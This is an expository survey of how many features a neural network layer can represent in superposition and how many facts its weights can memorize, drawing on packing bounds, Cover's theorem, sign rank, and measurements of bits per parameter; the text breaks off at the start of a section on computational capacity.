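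Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem needs more than small overlaps between pairs of directions. The usual condition is restricted isometry, which means that the sum of any few directions is about as long as it would be if they were perpendicular. Suitable random directions satisfy this condition at the stated width, but someone applying the theorem to a trained network would have to check that the network's directions do too.

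The difference between the decoders grows with k. With a million features, going from 20 active features to 80 multiplies k log(m/k) by about 3.5, the lower bound for linear readouts by about 9.5, and the upper bound for linear readouts by 16. Sparse optimization shows what information the activations retain, but a neuron in the next layer computes one fixed weighted sum, so the linear bounds are more relevant to what the network can use in a single step.

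### Worst case and typical case at width 4,096

Suppose 20 features are active at width 4,096, each with value 1, and a feature counts as present if the readout along its own direction is above ½. The coherence argument guarantees correct readouts for every combination of 20 features only if 20μ is below ½, so the overlap μ must be below 0.025. At that overlap, the packing formula guarantees only $e^{0.64}$, or about two directions, far fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular directions available at this width. Guaranteeing a million features by this formula would take a width of about 88,000.

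A designed arrangement might do better at width 4,096. The Welch bound permits a coherence as low as 1/64, and at that coherence 20 active features would add at most 0.31. The linear lower bound doesn't determine whether one can do better, because its constant is unspecified. But with a million features and more than 32 active, no arrangement can pass the coherence test, because 33 times the Welch bound exceeds ½.

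The coherence argument is pessimistic because it assumes that all 20 overlaps take their largest value and have the same sign. Overlaps between random directions are negative as often as positive, and they mostly cancel. The interference from 20 random features has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{20}{4096}} \approx 0.07,$$

so the threshold of ½ is about seven standard deviations away. If the interference follows a bell curve, an absent feature crosses the threshold on about four inputs in ten trillion. Even with a million features to check, fewer than one input in a million would contain an error.

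Bad combinations still exist. For a typical feature among a million random directions, activating the eight or so others that overlap with it most strongly in the positive direction is enough to push its readout above ½. But eight features picked at random will almost never be those eight. The number of active features a layer tolerates therefore depends heavily on which combinations matter:

| Standard, for a million random directions at width 4,096 | Active features k |
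|---|---|
| The coherence argument guarantees every combination | Up to 4 |
| Some combination makes a typical absent feature look present | From about 8 |
| About 97% of random combinations decode without any error | About 35 |

Borobia and colleagues prove a general version of the typical case for d² features with independent random directions, where the k active features are chosen uniformly at random. If k is at most a certain constant times d/log d, and d is large enough, thresholding every readout at ½ recovers the active set exactly with probability at least $1 - d^{-10}$. The proof follows the same reasoning as the calculation above. The variance of the interference on each feature is of order k/d, and a union bound over all features introduces the log d factor.

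For the same d² features, the coherence argument allows only k of order $\sqrt{d/\log d}$ to be active at once, so requiring random combinations to work, instead of all combinations, roughly squares the number that may be active. Thresholded linear readouts need a width quadratic in k if every combination must work, but for random combinations they need a width of order k log m, which is linear in k, as it is for sparse optimization.

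The unspecified constant matters a great deal at a realistic width. At d = 4,096, d² is about 16.8 million and d/log d is about 490, but the bell-curve estimate suggests that only about 30 features can be active for 96% of inputs to decode without error. With 40 active, a typical input would produce three or four false positives.

The theorem's probability is also taken over both the random directions and the random active set. As Borobia and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem guarantees nothing about one fixed set of directions, such as those of a trained network, without further conditions on their overlaps.

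On the same random inputs, they prove a companion result about linear readouts without a threshold. If each readout returns 1 when its own feature is active alone, the average squared error per feature is at least

$$\frac{k(m-d)}{2d(m-1)},$$

which is of order k/d when m is much larger than d. For 20 active features out of a million at width 4,096, a slightly sharper form of the bound gives about 0.0049. A feature that is active on 20 inputs in a million has a variance of only 0.00002. Measured by squared error, these readouts are about 240 times worse than ignoring the layer and always guessing the feature's average. Yet the same scores identify the active features almost perfectly after thresholding, because the threshold turns a million small errors into exact zeros. Shrinking the scores helps the squared error only a little, since the limit of d/m on a linear readout's average R² is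 0.4% here.

The coherence argument underestimates how many features can be active before a linear readout fails, even in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues used linear programming to find, for each feature in a small layer, the exact number of active features at which no thresholded linear readout works for every combination. With 800 random directions at width 400, some feature fails at about nine active features, while coherence guarantees only about two. They also trained small networks to minimize the fourth power of the error, and in these some feature failed at about eleven. Networks trained on the squared error failed as soon as two features were active.

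Real inputs presumably fall somewhere between the worst case and a random draw. A sentence about French cooking will activate many related features together. If those features also have similar directions, their overlaps add up instead of canceling, and the estimate of 0.07 is too low. Training can also take advantage of which features tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can be given opposite directions with little interference, and that features that often do can sometimes help reconstruct one another.

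### Fractional dimensions

The fractional dimensions of Scherlis and co-authors sum to at most d, which may seem hard to square with an exponential feature count. For directions of length one, a feature's share is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a whole dimension to itself. Each of three features 120° apart in a plane has ⅔ of a dimension, and each of four features pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron has ¾. In both cases the shares add up to the number of dimensions.

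To see why they can never add up to more, let S be the d-by-d matrix $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, and suppose that the directions span the whole space, so that S has an inverse. Then $w_i^\top S w_i$ is the sum of all squared overlaps with $w_i$, including its overlap with itself, and $C_i$ is one divided by that sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$C_i \le w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i .$$

The quantity on the right is the feature's leverage, and the leverages add up to the trace of $S^{-1}S$, which is $d$. Borobia and colleagues show that, for a feature with leverage $h_i$, $1/h_i - 1$ is the smallest total squared interference that a linear readout can achieve while giving the feature alone a score of 1. For a readout along the feature's own direction, the total is $1/C_i - 1$, where $C_i$ is the feature's fractional dimension.

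Whether sharing dimensions is worthwhile depends on how the features are distributed. Shi and colleagues summarize a toy model by Scherlis and co-authors that has independent features and a quadratic loss. In this model, if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, features of intermediate importance get fractions of a dimension. If it is below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is either present or absent has kurtosis above 3 when it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs.

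The limit on the sum does not set a minimum size for a usable share. With a million random directions at width 4,096, each feature has a fractional dimension of about 0.0041, and together they take up about 4,079 dimensions. Each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 244, so if they were all active, the interference would overwhelm the feature's own signal. But if 20 are active at random, the expected squared interference is 244 × 20/1,000,000, or about 0.0049, which is the square of the 0.07 found earlier. Adding features while k stays fixed increases the total squared overlap, but it lowers the chance that any given feature is active by the same factor, so the typical interference stays near $\sqrt{k/d}$. The number of features matters only because each one adds a readout that could go wrong, and with a fixed threshold the chance of an error in each readout falls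 exponentially with d/k.

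## How counts of labelings and counts of features are related

A yes-or-no feature labels each input by whether the input has that feature. If a linear readout with a threshold detects the feature correctly on every input in a set, the feature's labeling of that set is separable. A layer with m features that are linearly readable in this way therefore has at least m separable labelings of the set, provided that no two features agree on every input in it.

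| Input | In French | Mentions a dog | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | − | − | − |
| Il pleut | + | − | + |
| The dog is asleep | − | + | + |
| Le chien dort | + | + | − |

Each column of this table is a labeling of four inputs, and each row is the on/off pattern of one input. Cover's theorem gives the number of possible columns that a readout can reproduce. A claim about features concerns a few particular columns, which have to stay correct when rows for new inputs are added.

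The last column shows that a combination of separable features may not be separable. Suppose the activations are sums of feature directions and these inputs have no other features. The activations for the first and fourth rows then add up to the same vector as those for the second and third. The column is the XOR labeling again, and no linear readout can produce it at any width, although each of the two features may be perfectly readable. A network could still compute the property and give it its own direction, but that would add a feature to the layer.

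The number of separable labelings limits the number of features, because features that differ on a set of P inputs need different separable labelings. There can be at most C(P, d) such features. At width 4,096 with 8,192 inputs, this limit is $2^{8191}$, which is far too large to be useful. The share of labelings that are separable doesn't show whether a layer has few features or many.

### Many features when almost no labeling is separable

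Suppose that a layer of width 4,096 represents 10,000 yes-or-no features, of which at most three are active on any input. The number of possible patterns is

$$\binom{10000}{3}+\binom{10000}{2}+10000+1 \approx 1.67 \times 10^{11}.$$

If each pattern occurs as one input, the number of inputs is about 20 million times Cover's threshold of 8,192. Even if the inputs were in general position and a bias were allowed, fewer than $2^{110{,}000}$ of the roughly $2^{167\text{ billion}}$ labelings would be separable, so a labeling chosen by coin tosses has essentially no chance of being separable.

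All 10,000 feature labelings can still be separable. If each active feature has value 1, we can read each feature along its own direction and set the threshold at ½. The interference bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that this labels every pattern correctly if all overlaps are below 1/6. At width 4,096, the packing formula guarantees about 2 × 10¹² directions within that limit. For 10,000 features, a width of about 1,330 is enough.

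These labelings are easy to separate because each one depends on a single term in the sum that makes up the activations. A coin-toss labeling has no such structure, so it may put "French, dog" on one side and "French, dog, question" on the other, then swap the sides for a similar pair.

Sparsity moves the two capacities in opposite directions. With k = 3, the threshold that Häberle and Bölcskei derive for labelings of sparse data is only six inputs, but the layer can hold more features than it could with a larger k.

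### Every labeling separable, and no features

The opposite case takes a few lines of algebra. Take 4,096 inputs whose activations at width 4,096 are linearly independent, and make these activations the rows of a square matrix H. Independence means that H has an inverse. For any list y of labels +1 and −1, the weights

$$w = H^{-1}y$$

give every input a score exactly equal to its label. All $2^{4096}$ labelings, or about $10^{1233}$, are separable.

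This argument holds for any 4,096 inputs whose activations are independent, even images of random noise. If each separable labeling counted as a feature, the layer would have $10^{1233}$ features for those noise images.

One could reply that most of these labelings are near-duplicates and that we should count only those that are nearly uncorrelated. That doesn't help much. Label the inputs by coin tosses, and measure the correlation between two labelings by multiplying their labels on each input and averaging the products. With P inputs, this average behaves exactly like the inner product of two random directions in P dimensions, so the packing formula guarantees

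$$e^{P\varepsilon^2/4}$$

labelings whose correlations all stay below ε in absolute value. For 4,096 inputs, that is about 28,000 labelings at ε = 0.1. They are all separable, because every labeling of these inputs is.

Coin-toss labelings, unlike features, have no meaning that extends to new inputs. A layer that represents "in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a question" has to give the right three answers for a French question about a dog, even if that combination never came up before. The 28,000 readouts for the coin-toss labelings will also give answers on a new input, but those answers can't be right or wrong, because coins were tossed only for the original inputs.

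Counting separable labelings also overstates the number of features when the features are real. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, with at most three active at once. The labeling "feature 1 or feature 2" is also separable if all overlaps between feature directions are below 1/11, which random directions at width 4,096 achieve more often than not. The sum of the two features' readouts is then below 6/11 if both are absent and above 6/11 if at least one is present. Pairs like this add about 50 million separable labelings, but the layer still has 10,000 features.

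### Counting the patterns that readouts can show

The score w · x is symmetric in the weights w and the activations x, so Cover's formula still holds when they swap roles. We can fix m readouts and vary the activation vector, instead of fixing P inputs and varying the readout. If the readouts are in general position and their thresholds are zero, C(m, d) is the number of on/off patterns they can produce. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) use the formula this way in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* for classifiers that can assign several labels to one item.

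In two dimensions, three readouts can produce six of the eight patterns. If they point 120° apart, their directions sum to zero. Their scores for any activation vector then also sum to zero, so the three scores can never be all positive or all negative. Giving each readout its own threshold raises the number to seven, as Grivas and colleagues note, but never to eight.

The same reasoning works for any m greater than d. The readouts $v_i$ are then linearly dependent, so there are numbers $c_i$, not all zero, with

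$$c_1 (v_1 \cdot x) + c_2 (v_2 \cdot x) + \dots + c_m (v_m \cdot x) = 0$$

for every activation vector x. Now try to switch on each readout with a positive $c_i$ and switch off each one with a negative $c_i$. With thresholds at zero, every nonzero term in the sum would be positive, which is impossible. With other thresholds, the readouts may be able to show this pattern or its exact opposite, but not both. All $2^m$ patterns are available only if m is at most d, and in that case linearly independent readouts do allow them all, since one can solve for any list of scores.

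Superposition with linear readouts needs a restriction on which features occur together. A layer of width 4,096, for example, cannot make 10,000 features readable in every combination. With thresholds at zero, fewer than one in $10^{70}$ of the $2^{10000}$ patterns are available, the same share as for labelings of 10,000 inputs. Sparsity avoids this problem by ruling out nearly all patterns in advance. There are 1.67 × 10¹¹ patterns with at most three active features, a tiny fraction of the number available.

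The formula doesn't determine which patterns are available, though. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, study a layer of m random ReLU units with d inputs. They use Cover's theorem to show that if m/d is below 2, then in the limit of large d some input vector almost certainly switches off every unit. The theorem applies to this particular pattern because reversing the sign of a random readout leaves its distribution unchanged, so every pattern is equally likely to be available, with probability C(m, d)/$2^m$.

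For 10,000 random readouts at width 4,096 with thresholds at zero, the pattern "only features 1, 2 and 3" is therefore almost certainly unavailable. With thresholds at ½, the earlier interference argument shows that this pattern and every other pattern of at most three features are available. The total number of available patterns rises by only about a fifth. Raising the thresholds mainly changes which patterns are available, because an absent feature's score no longer has to fall below zero.

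A trained layer may be unable to produce some of the sparse patterns it needs. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier to assign 8,921 medical codes to hospital records through a layer of 50 dimensions. One record in the test set had seven codes, and they found that no activation vector could make the classifier output that combination. Their method uses linear programming to look for the largest ball of activation vectors that all produce the desired pattern. A tiny ball means that the pattern is possible but a slight disturbance to the activation vector would change it.

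### Any number of features on a circle

Two dimensions are enough to separate any number of features if only one is active at a time and disturbances don't matter. Suppose m inputs lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, and each has one feature that no other input has. If each feature is read along the direction of its own input, that input scores 1, its two neighbors score cos(2π/m), and all others score less. A threshold between cos(2π/m) and 1 then separates the feature's input from the rest.

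The cost is the margin, the gap between the scores of positive and negative inputs:

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{m} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{m^2}.$$

| Features m | Gap between scores | Distance between neighboring inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00063 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000063 |

As the number of features m grows, the gap shrinks much faster than the distance between neighbors. With a threshold halfway across the gap, a readout tolerates disturbances of up to about π²/m². A decoder that compares all m scores and picks the highest tolerates up to about π/m, which is over 300 times as much for 1,000 features. Nearly perpendicular directions avoid this shrinking gap. By the packing formula, about 221 dimensions are enough for a million features that are active one at a time, with a gap of at least ½.

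The circle also fails when two features are active at once, because their directions add. If the features of the first and third inputs are both active with value 1, their sum points exactly along the direction of the second input's feature, so that feature's readout gives the highest score.

A table's sign rank is the smallest width at which some choice of activations and readouts reproduces all its labels with thresholds at zero. *A ℤ₂-Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds* (2026) notes that learning theorists also call it dimension complexity. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives a sign rank of exactly 3 for tables of four or more inputs in which every input has exactly one feature of its own. Placing the activations on a circle uses two dimensions plus a threshold, which accounts for the third dimension.

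More active features need surprisingly few extra dimensions. Grivas and colleagues prove that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every pattern of at most k active features available, however many features there are. Waves around the circle give a simple way to see this. Assign each feature an angle t, and let its readout be

$$(1, \cos t, \sin t, \dots, \cos kt, \sin kt).$$

To switch on the features at angles $a_1, \dots, a_k$, choose the activation vector that produces the scores

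$$s(t) = c - \prod_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(1-\cos(t-a_j)\bigr).$$

The product is zero at the chosen angles and positive at all others. If c is positive and small enough, the score is positive for the chosen features and negative for the rest. A product of k such factors contains only waves with at most k cycles, so 2k + 1 numbers can describe it. No medical record that Grivas and colleagues used had more than 80 codes, so 161 dimensions would guarantee every combination of up to 80 codes.

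This is compatible with the width of order k² log m from the discussion of linear readouts, because that result rests on different assumptions. It assumes that activations are sums of fixed feature directions, and its upper bound also assumes that every score is accurate to within ε. The wave construction gives each pattern its own activation vector and requires only the correct sign. Its margins can also be extremely small, because neighboring features make every factor in the product close to zero.

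### How much width a margin requires

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate the width needed for a given margin. They study document retrieval, where each query should match its k relevant documents and no others. Queries correspond to inputs and documents to features, so the same mathematics applies here. All vectors have length 1, and the margin γ is the minimum distance between any score and zero, which is half the gap in the circle example.

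In 2k + 1 dimensions, they guarantee a margin of at least

$$(2m)^{-2k}(2k)^{-1/4}.$$

For 10,000 features with three active, the margin is about $10^{-26}$ in seven dimensions. For m features with k active, the best possible margin with unlimited width is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ when k is large but still small compared with m. A margin of this order requires a width of order k log(m/k), and that width is sufficient.

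This width is linear in k up to the logarithm, even though the readouts are linear and have to work for every combination. When the activations are sums of feature directions, the required width is nearly quadratic in k. The smaller width is possible because the activation vector for each pattern can be chosen freely. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* raises the question of when linear readouts can work without linear representation, and the retrieval results answer it for yes-or-no features. They don't show that a language model's earlier layers compute such vectors. When Bangachev and colleagues trained retrieval vectors directly, one common training objective reached a positive margin in far fewer dimensions than another, so whether training finds suitable vectors depends on the objective as well as on whether they exist.

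A larger margin makes readouts less sensitive to small changes in the input, allows coarser rounding, and can keep features readable in larger combinations. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if every set of k features is readable with margin γ, then every set of up to k + 2γk features is readable too. If the original guarantee covered 100 active features, the best possible margin extends it to about $k + \sqrt{k}$, or 110, while a margin of $10^{-26}$ leaves it at 100.

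### Limits from finite precision

With unlimited precision, even a single activation could store any number of yes-or-no features, one in each binary digit, for a decoder able to read the digits. Real activations have limited range and precision. If every activation lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, then each activation has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values. A layer of width d can therefore distinguish at most

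$$N \le \left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^d$$

activation vectors, as Shi and colleagues point out. This limit applies to every decoder, linear or not.

Suppose each activation has 256 distinguishable values, or 8 bits. Two activations between −1 and 1 can then represent at most 65,536 different vectors. But rounding can shift a score on the circle by up to 0.0055, so thresholds halfway across the gap are guaranteed to work for only 42 features. The bound of 65,536 limits how many inputs the layer can tell apart, which can be far more than the number of features that linear readouts can recover.

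Requiring a margin leads to a similar formula. Bangachev and colleagues quote an earlier result that the number of patterns with exactly k active features cannot exceed $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$, because the activation vectors for different patterns must be a minimum distance apart that depends on the margin. For 10,000 features with three active and a margin of 0.1, this requires at least 11 dimensions, while the precision bound alone requires only five activations of 8 bits each.

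At width 4,096 and 8 bits per activation, the precision bound allows $2^{32{,}768}$ distinguishable vectors, so no decoder could recover more than 32,768 yes-or-no features in every combination. Linear readouts could recover at most 4,096. The bound is much less restrictive for sparse features. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 338 bits, which 43 activations could hold. A layer of width 4,096 has almost a hundred times as many activations, so interference would become a problem for linear readouts long before precision ran out.

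## How many arbitrary facts the weights can memorize

Activations change with every input, so a network has to store lasting facts, such as "the capital of France is Paris", in its weights. Memorization capacity is the largest number Q of arbitrary input-output pairs that some setting of the weights reproduces. Q can be larger if the definition requires the network to fit only a typical random assignment of outputs, rather than every possible one.

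### From one readout to many

For a single linear readout, memorization capacity and dichotomy capacity are the same. The readout memorizes a yes-or-no label for each input using only its own d weights, so Cover's threshold of 2d inputs amounts to two random labels per weight. Each random label is one bit, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites 2 bits per parameter as the classical result for single-layer networks.

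Adding readouts to a layer lets it store more labels without changing the threshold for separable labelings. Suppose each row of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is a readout with its own random labeling of the same 7,800 inputs. By Cover's formula, the chance that all 4,096 labelings are separable is about 98%, in which case the matrix stores about 32 million labels. The threshold is still 8,192 inputs, because adding readouts does not change the input vectors that each readout must separate.

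Adding a layer widens the gap between these capacities. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that a two-layer network of threshold neurons can memorize yes-or-no labels for Q points in general position in d dimensions with Q/d neurons, rounded up (recalled in Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020, *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*). At width 4,096, 245 neurons can memorize a million labels, over 120 times as many as a single readout can typically fit.

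The construction divides the positive points, assumed to be at most half of the Q points, into groups of d. One flat boundary can pass through all d points of a group while missing every other point. Two neurons with boundaries slightly to either side of it can then pick out exactly that group, and the output neuron responds if any group is detected. The Q/(2d) groups require Q/d neurons with d weights each, so the network uses about one weight per label.

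### Fewer weights but the same number of bits

Memorizing Q random yes-or-no labels takes at least Q bits of weights in total, whatever the architecture. This doesn't set a minimum number of weights if each one can be extremely precise.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, exploit this freedom. Their networks memorize Q pairs with only about √Q weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The networks are 12 neurons wide and very deep, and they work in three stages:

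1. The first layers project the inputs onto a line, spaced so that each input has its own rounded position.
2. The line is cut into about √Q intervals with about √Q inputs each. For every interval, the weights contain two very long integers, one listing the positions of its inputs and the other their labels. The next layers select the two integers for the current input's interval.
3. The remaining layers read both integers a few digits at a time. When a listed position matches the current input, the network outputs the corresponding label.

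Each long integer takes about √Q bits, so √Q weights of that size hold about Q bits. A million labels would need on the order of 1,000 weights with 1,000 bits each.

Vardi and colleagues also prove that, for any a between 0 and ½, about $Q^{1-a}$ weights are enough if each has about $Q^a$ bits. Precision beyond √Q bits doesn't reduce the number of weights further, because the VC dimension of a network with W weights is at most of order W². The construction assumes that the inputs are a minimum distance apart. Without such an assumption, the number of weights must grow in proportion to Q.

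*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) shows that the √Q scaling holds for transformers that predict one output per input sequence. But practical networks use 16 or 32 bits per weight, however many facts they store. At 16 bits, storing a million random labels takes at least 62,500 weights, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of labels.

### Linear associative memories

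A fact usually has more than two possible answers. The simplest model of this is a linear associative memory, a single d-by-d matrix W that links Q inputs to Q targets. Each input has an embedding $e_i$ and each target an embedding $u_i$, all drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Given input i, the score of candidate target j is

$$s_{ji} = u_j^\top W e_i .$$

The memory recalls fact i if the correct target has the highest of the Q scores. W may depend on all the embeddings.

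For large $d$, some matrix can recall all $Q$ facts if $Q \ln Q$ is below $d^2/2$, and none can if it is above. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derived this threshold for a simplified problem in which each input has its own independent set of competing targets. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved it for the original problem, in which the inputs share targets.

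The logarithm comes from the competition between targets. If correct scores are about 1, competing scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √Q/d. The largest of Q such scores is around $\sqrt{2 \ln Q}$ standard deviations above zero. It reaches 1 when

$$\frac{\sqrt{2Q\ln Q}}{d} = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q \ln Q = \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

At width 4,096, this gives about 628,000 facts. It takes about 19 bits to specify one target out of 628,000, so the facts contain at most about 12 million bits, or 0.72 bits per weight.

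The best matrix lifts each correct score just above the strongest competing score. The Hebbian rule is simpler and sums the products $u_i e_i^\top$ over all the facts. Its correct scores vary as much as the competing ones, so some correct scores are unusually low. The rule makes about Q² comparisons between a correct score and a competing one, and the worst of these fails once Q ln Q exceeds d²/8.

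The number of stored facts also depends on how strictly recall is defined. Barnfield and colleagues analyze a weaker criterion, under which the correct target must outscore the average of its strongest competitors. If the average covers the strongest 1% of competitors, a target that meets the criterion must rank in about the top 1%.

| What the correct target must outscore | Limit for large d | Facts at width 4,096 |
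|---|---|---|
| Every competitor, using the Hebbian rule | Q ln Q = d²/8 | 174,000 |
| Every competitor, using the best matrix | Q ln Q = d²/2 | 628,000 |
| The average of the strongest 1% of competitors, for nearly all facts | Q ≈ 0.123d² | 2.1 million |
| The average of all competitors | Q = 2d² | 34 million |

In the last row, each fact imposes one yes-or-no condition on the d² weights, so the limit is two facts per weight, as in Cover's theorem.

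These limits are approximate at realistic widths. In experiments by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices stored more facts than the formula predicts, because the corrections shrink slowly, roughly as 1/ln Q. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the 628,000 facts to about 860,000, or roughly one bit per weight.

### Bits per parameter in trained language models

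The theorems describe the best possible weights, but training may not find them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models store in practice by training them on generated biographies of fictional people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Apart from the name, these details contain about 47.6 bits per person. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's prediction errors on the names and details to calculate how many bits it had learned, ignoring the rest of each sentence.

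When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The 2-bit figure held across different depths, widths and architectures. Capacity was almost unchanged when the trained weights were rounded from 16 bits to 8, but fell to 0.7 bits per parameter when they were rounded to 4. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they had learned more than the wording of particular sentences.

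Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence contains exactly 704 bits. They measured how much of a sequence a model had memorized by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the trained model from 704. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Because training may miss the best weights, they treat their figures as lower bounds on capacity.

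*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) reports a measurement that at first seems to contradict this linear scaling. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and searched for the smallest width at which a model recalled every fact. That width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and 49,920 facts needed a width of 19. They describe this as capacity growing exponentially with width.

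But the number of parameters grew much faster than the width. Every subject and object had its own embedding, so the embedding table grew with the dataset and made up 99% of the parameters at the largest size. With all parameters included, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes.

Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues supports counting capacity in bits. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations, which shrank the embedding table. The required width rose from 6 to 45, but their formulas give about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, a much smaller change.

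It isn't clear why Morris and colleagues found a higher figure than the other two teams. They gave credit for partial memorization, whereas Basareh and colleagues counted a dataset only if the model recalled all of it. But Allen-Zhu and Li also gave partial credit and still found about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed language models from the facts they recall, puts the range in the literature at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

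A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so the estimates convert as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per weight | Bits for the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 17 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 34 million |
| Random triples, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 | 34 to 37 million |
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 60 million |
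| Ceiling for 16-bit weights | 16 | 268 million |

At 2 bits per weight, the matrix's share would cover about 600,000 of the fictional people. This estimate assumes that the stored information is spread evenly over all the weights, which is doubtful for any particular matrix. The experiments measured only whole models, and the same facts can end up in different parts of a network. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feedforward layers from their models, the remaining weights still stored about 2 bits each with 1,000 appearances per fact. The estimate also assumes that training has filled the model with random data. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they learned general patterns.

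### When a model stores its training examples

A memorized item can have its own direction in activation space, just as a feature can. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, demonstrated this with Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network, which compresses and reconstructs features. They compressed 10,000 features, each active on one input in 1,000, into two dimensions. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, they used a limited number T of training examples, each rescaled to length one.

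With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations of the examples formed a regular polygon. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. With intermediate numbers of examples, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern.

The polygon works because the examples rarely overlap. A typical example has about ten active features out of 10,000, so about 99% of pairs have none in common. Suppose that no two training examples share a feature, and place their activations at equal angles on a circle of radius r. When example i is the input, the readouts for its own features equal their true values times r². The readouts for any other example's features equal their values times at most $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$. Subtracting that amount from every readout leaves zero or less for the other examples, and the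 ReLU sets what is negative to zero. The reconstruction of example i is exact if

$$r^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\right) = 1 .$$

This is the earlier arrangement of features on a circle, with each training example acting as a feature that only one input has. Here the gap between scores is fixed at 1, so the circle's radius has to grow instead, from about 1.2 for five examples to about 22.5 for 100. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited precision, the network can memorize any number of perpendicular examples this way. In their trained networks, the activations grew longer as the number of examples rose to about 30, then shrank rapidly with more examples.

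As the number of examples increased, the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaked as the networks switched from storing examples to storing features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three stages, although his networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. When he varied how rare the features were, the switch occurred once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

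Jermyn also found that examples and features can share the same layer. In a training set of 30,000 examples, he repeated one example five times. The network gave this example its own direction alongside four ordinary features and dropped the fifth feature. Counting the network's directions would therefore overstate the number of features by one. On the training data, the example's direction looks like a very sparse feature, because it responds strongly to one input and hardly at all to the others.

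Henighan and colleagues call the work very preliminary and leave open whether large models store examples this way. They chose sparse data of equal length partly because such data are easier to memorize.

### Many facts can share the same features

Most stored facts don't need a feature of their own. Allen-Zhu and Li's fictional people each have six independently chosen details, so ten million people have 60 million facts. The details come from far fewer options: 2 pronouns, 12 months, 28 days, 200 years, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Names have three parts, with 400, 400 and 1,000 options. So 2,905 features are enough to describe every name and every answer, and a layer of width 4,096 could represent them all without superposition.

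These features aren't enough to connect names with answers, because a linear readout adds up separate contributions from the three parts of a name and so can't assign an arbitrary employer to every combination. An earlier layer could solve this by giving each person a separate direction, which would add ten million features, or by spreading the lookup over many neurons, with no direction for any one person. The number of stored facts is the same either way, so we can't tell from it which method the network has learned.

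The numbers also respond differently to changes in the network. Adding layers of the same width gives a model more weights and so more room for facts, but it doesn't change the number of dimensions in each existing layer. A layer of width 4,096 has room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2, while a single matrix can link only about 628,000 random inputs to their correct targets. A bound on facts therefore can't serve as a bound on how many directions fit in a layer.

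Memorization is also a poor model for computing new features from old ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network could compute "feature 1 and feature 2" by memorizing the answer for every possible input, but that this would be very inefficient. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with at most two active, the network would have to memorize the answers for all 500,501 patterns. Specifying the rule only requires identifying one pair of features, which takes about 19 bits.

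## How many features a layer can compute

Earlier layers have to compute every feature a layer holds, using a limited number of neurons and weights. Computational capacity is the number of new features a layer or a shallow network can compute from features already in superposition. For broad families of tasks, it is far smaller than the number of features a layer can hold.

### Holding a feature and producing one

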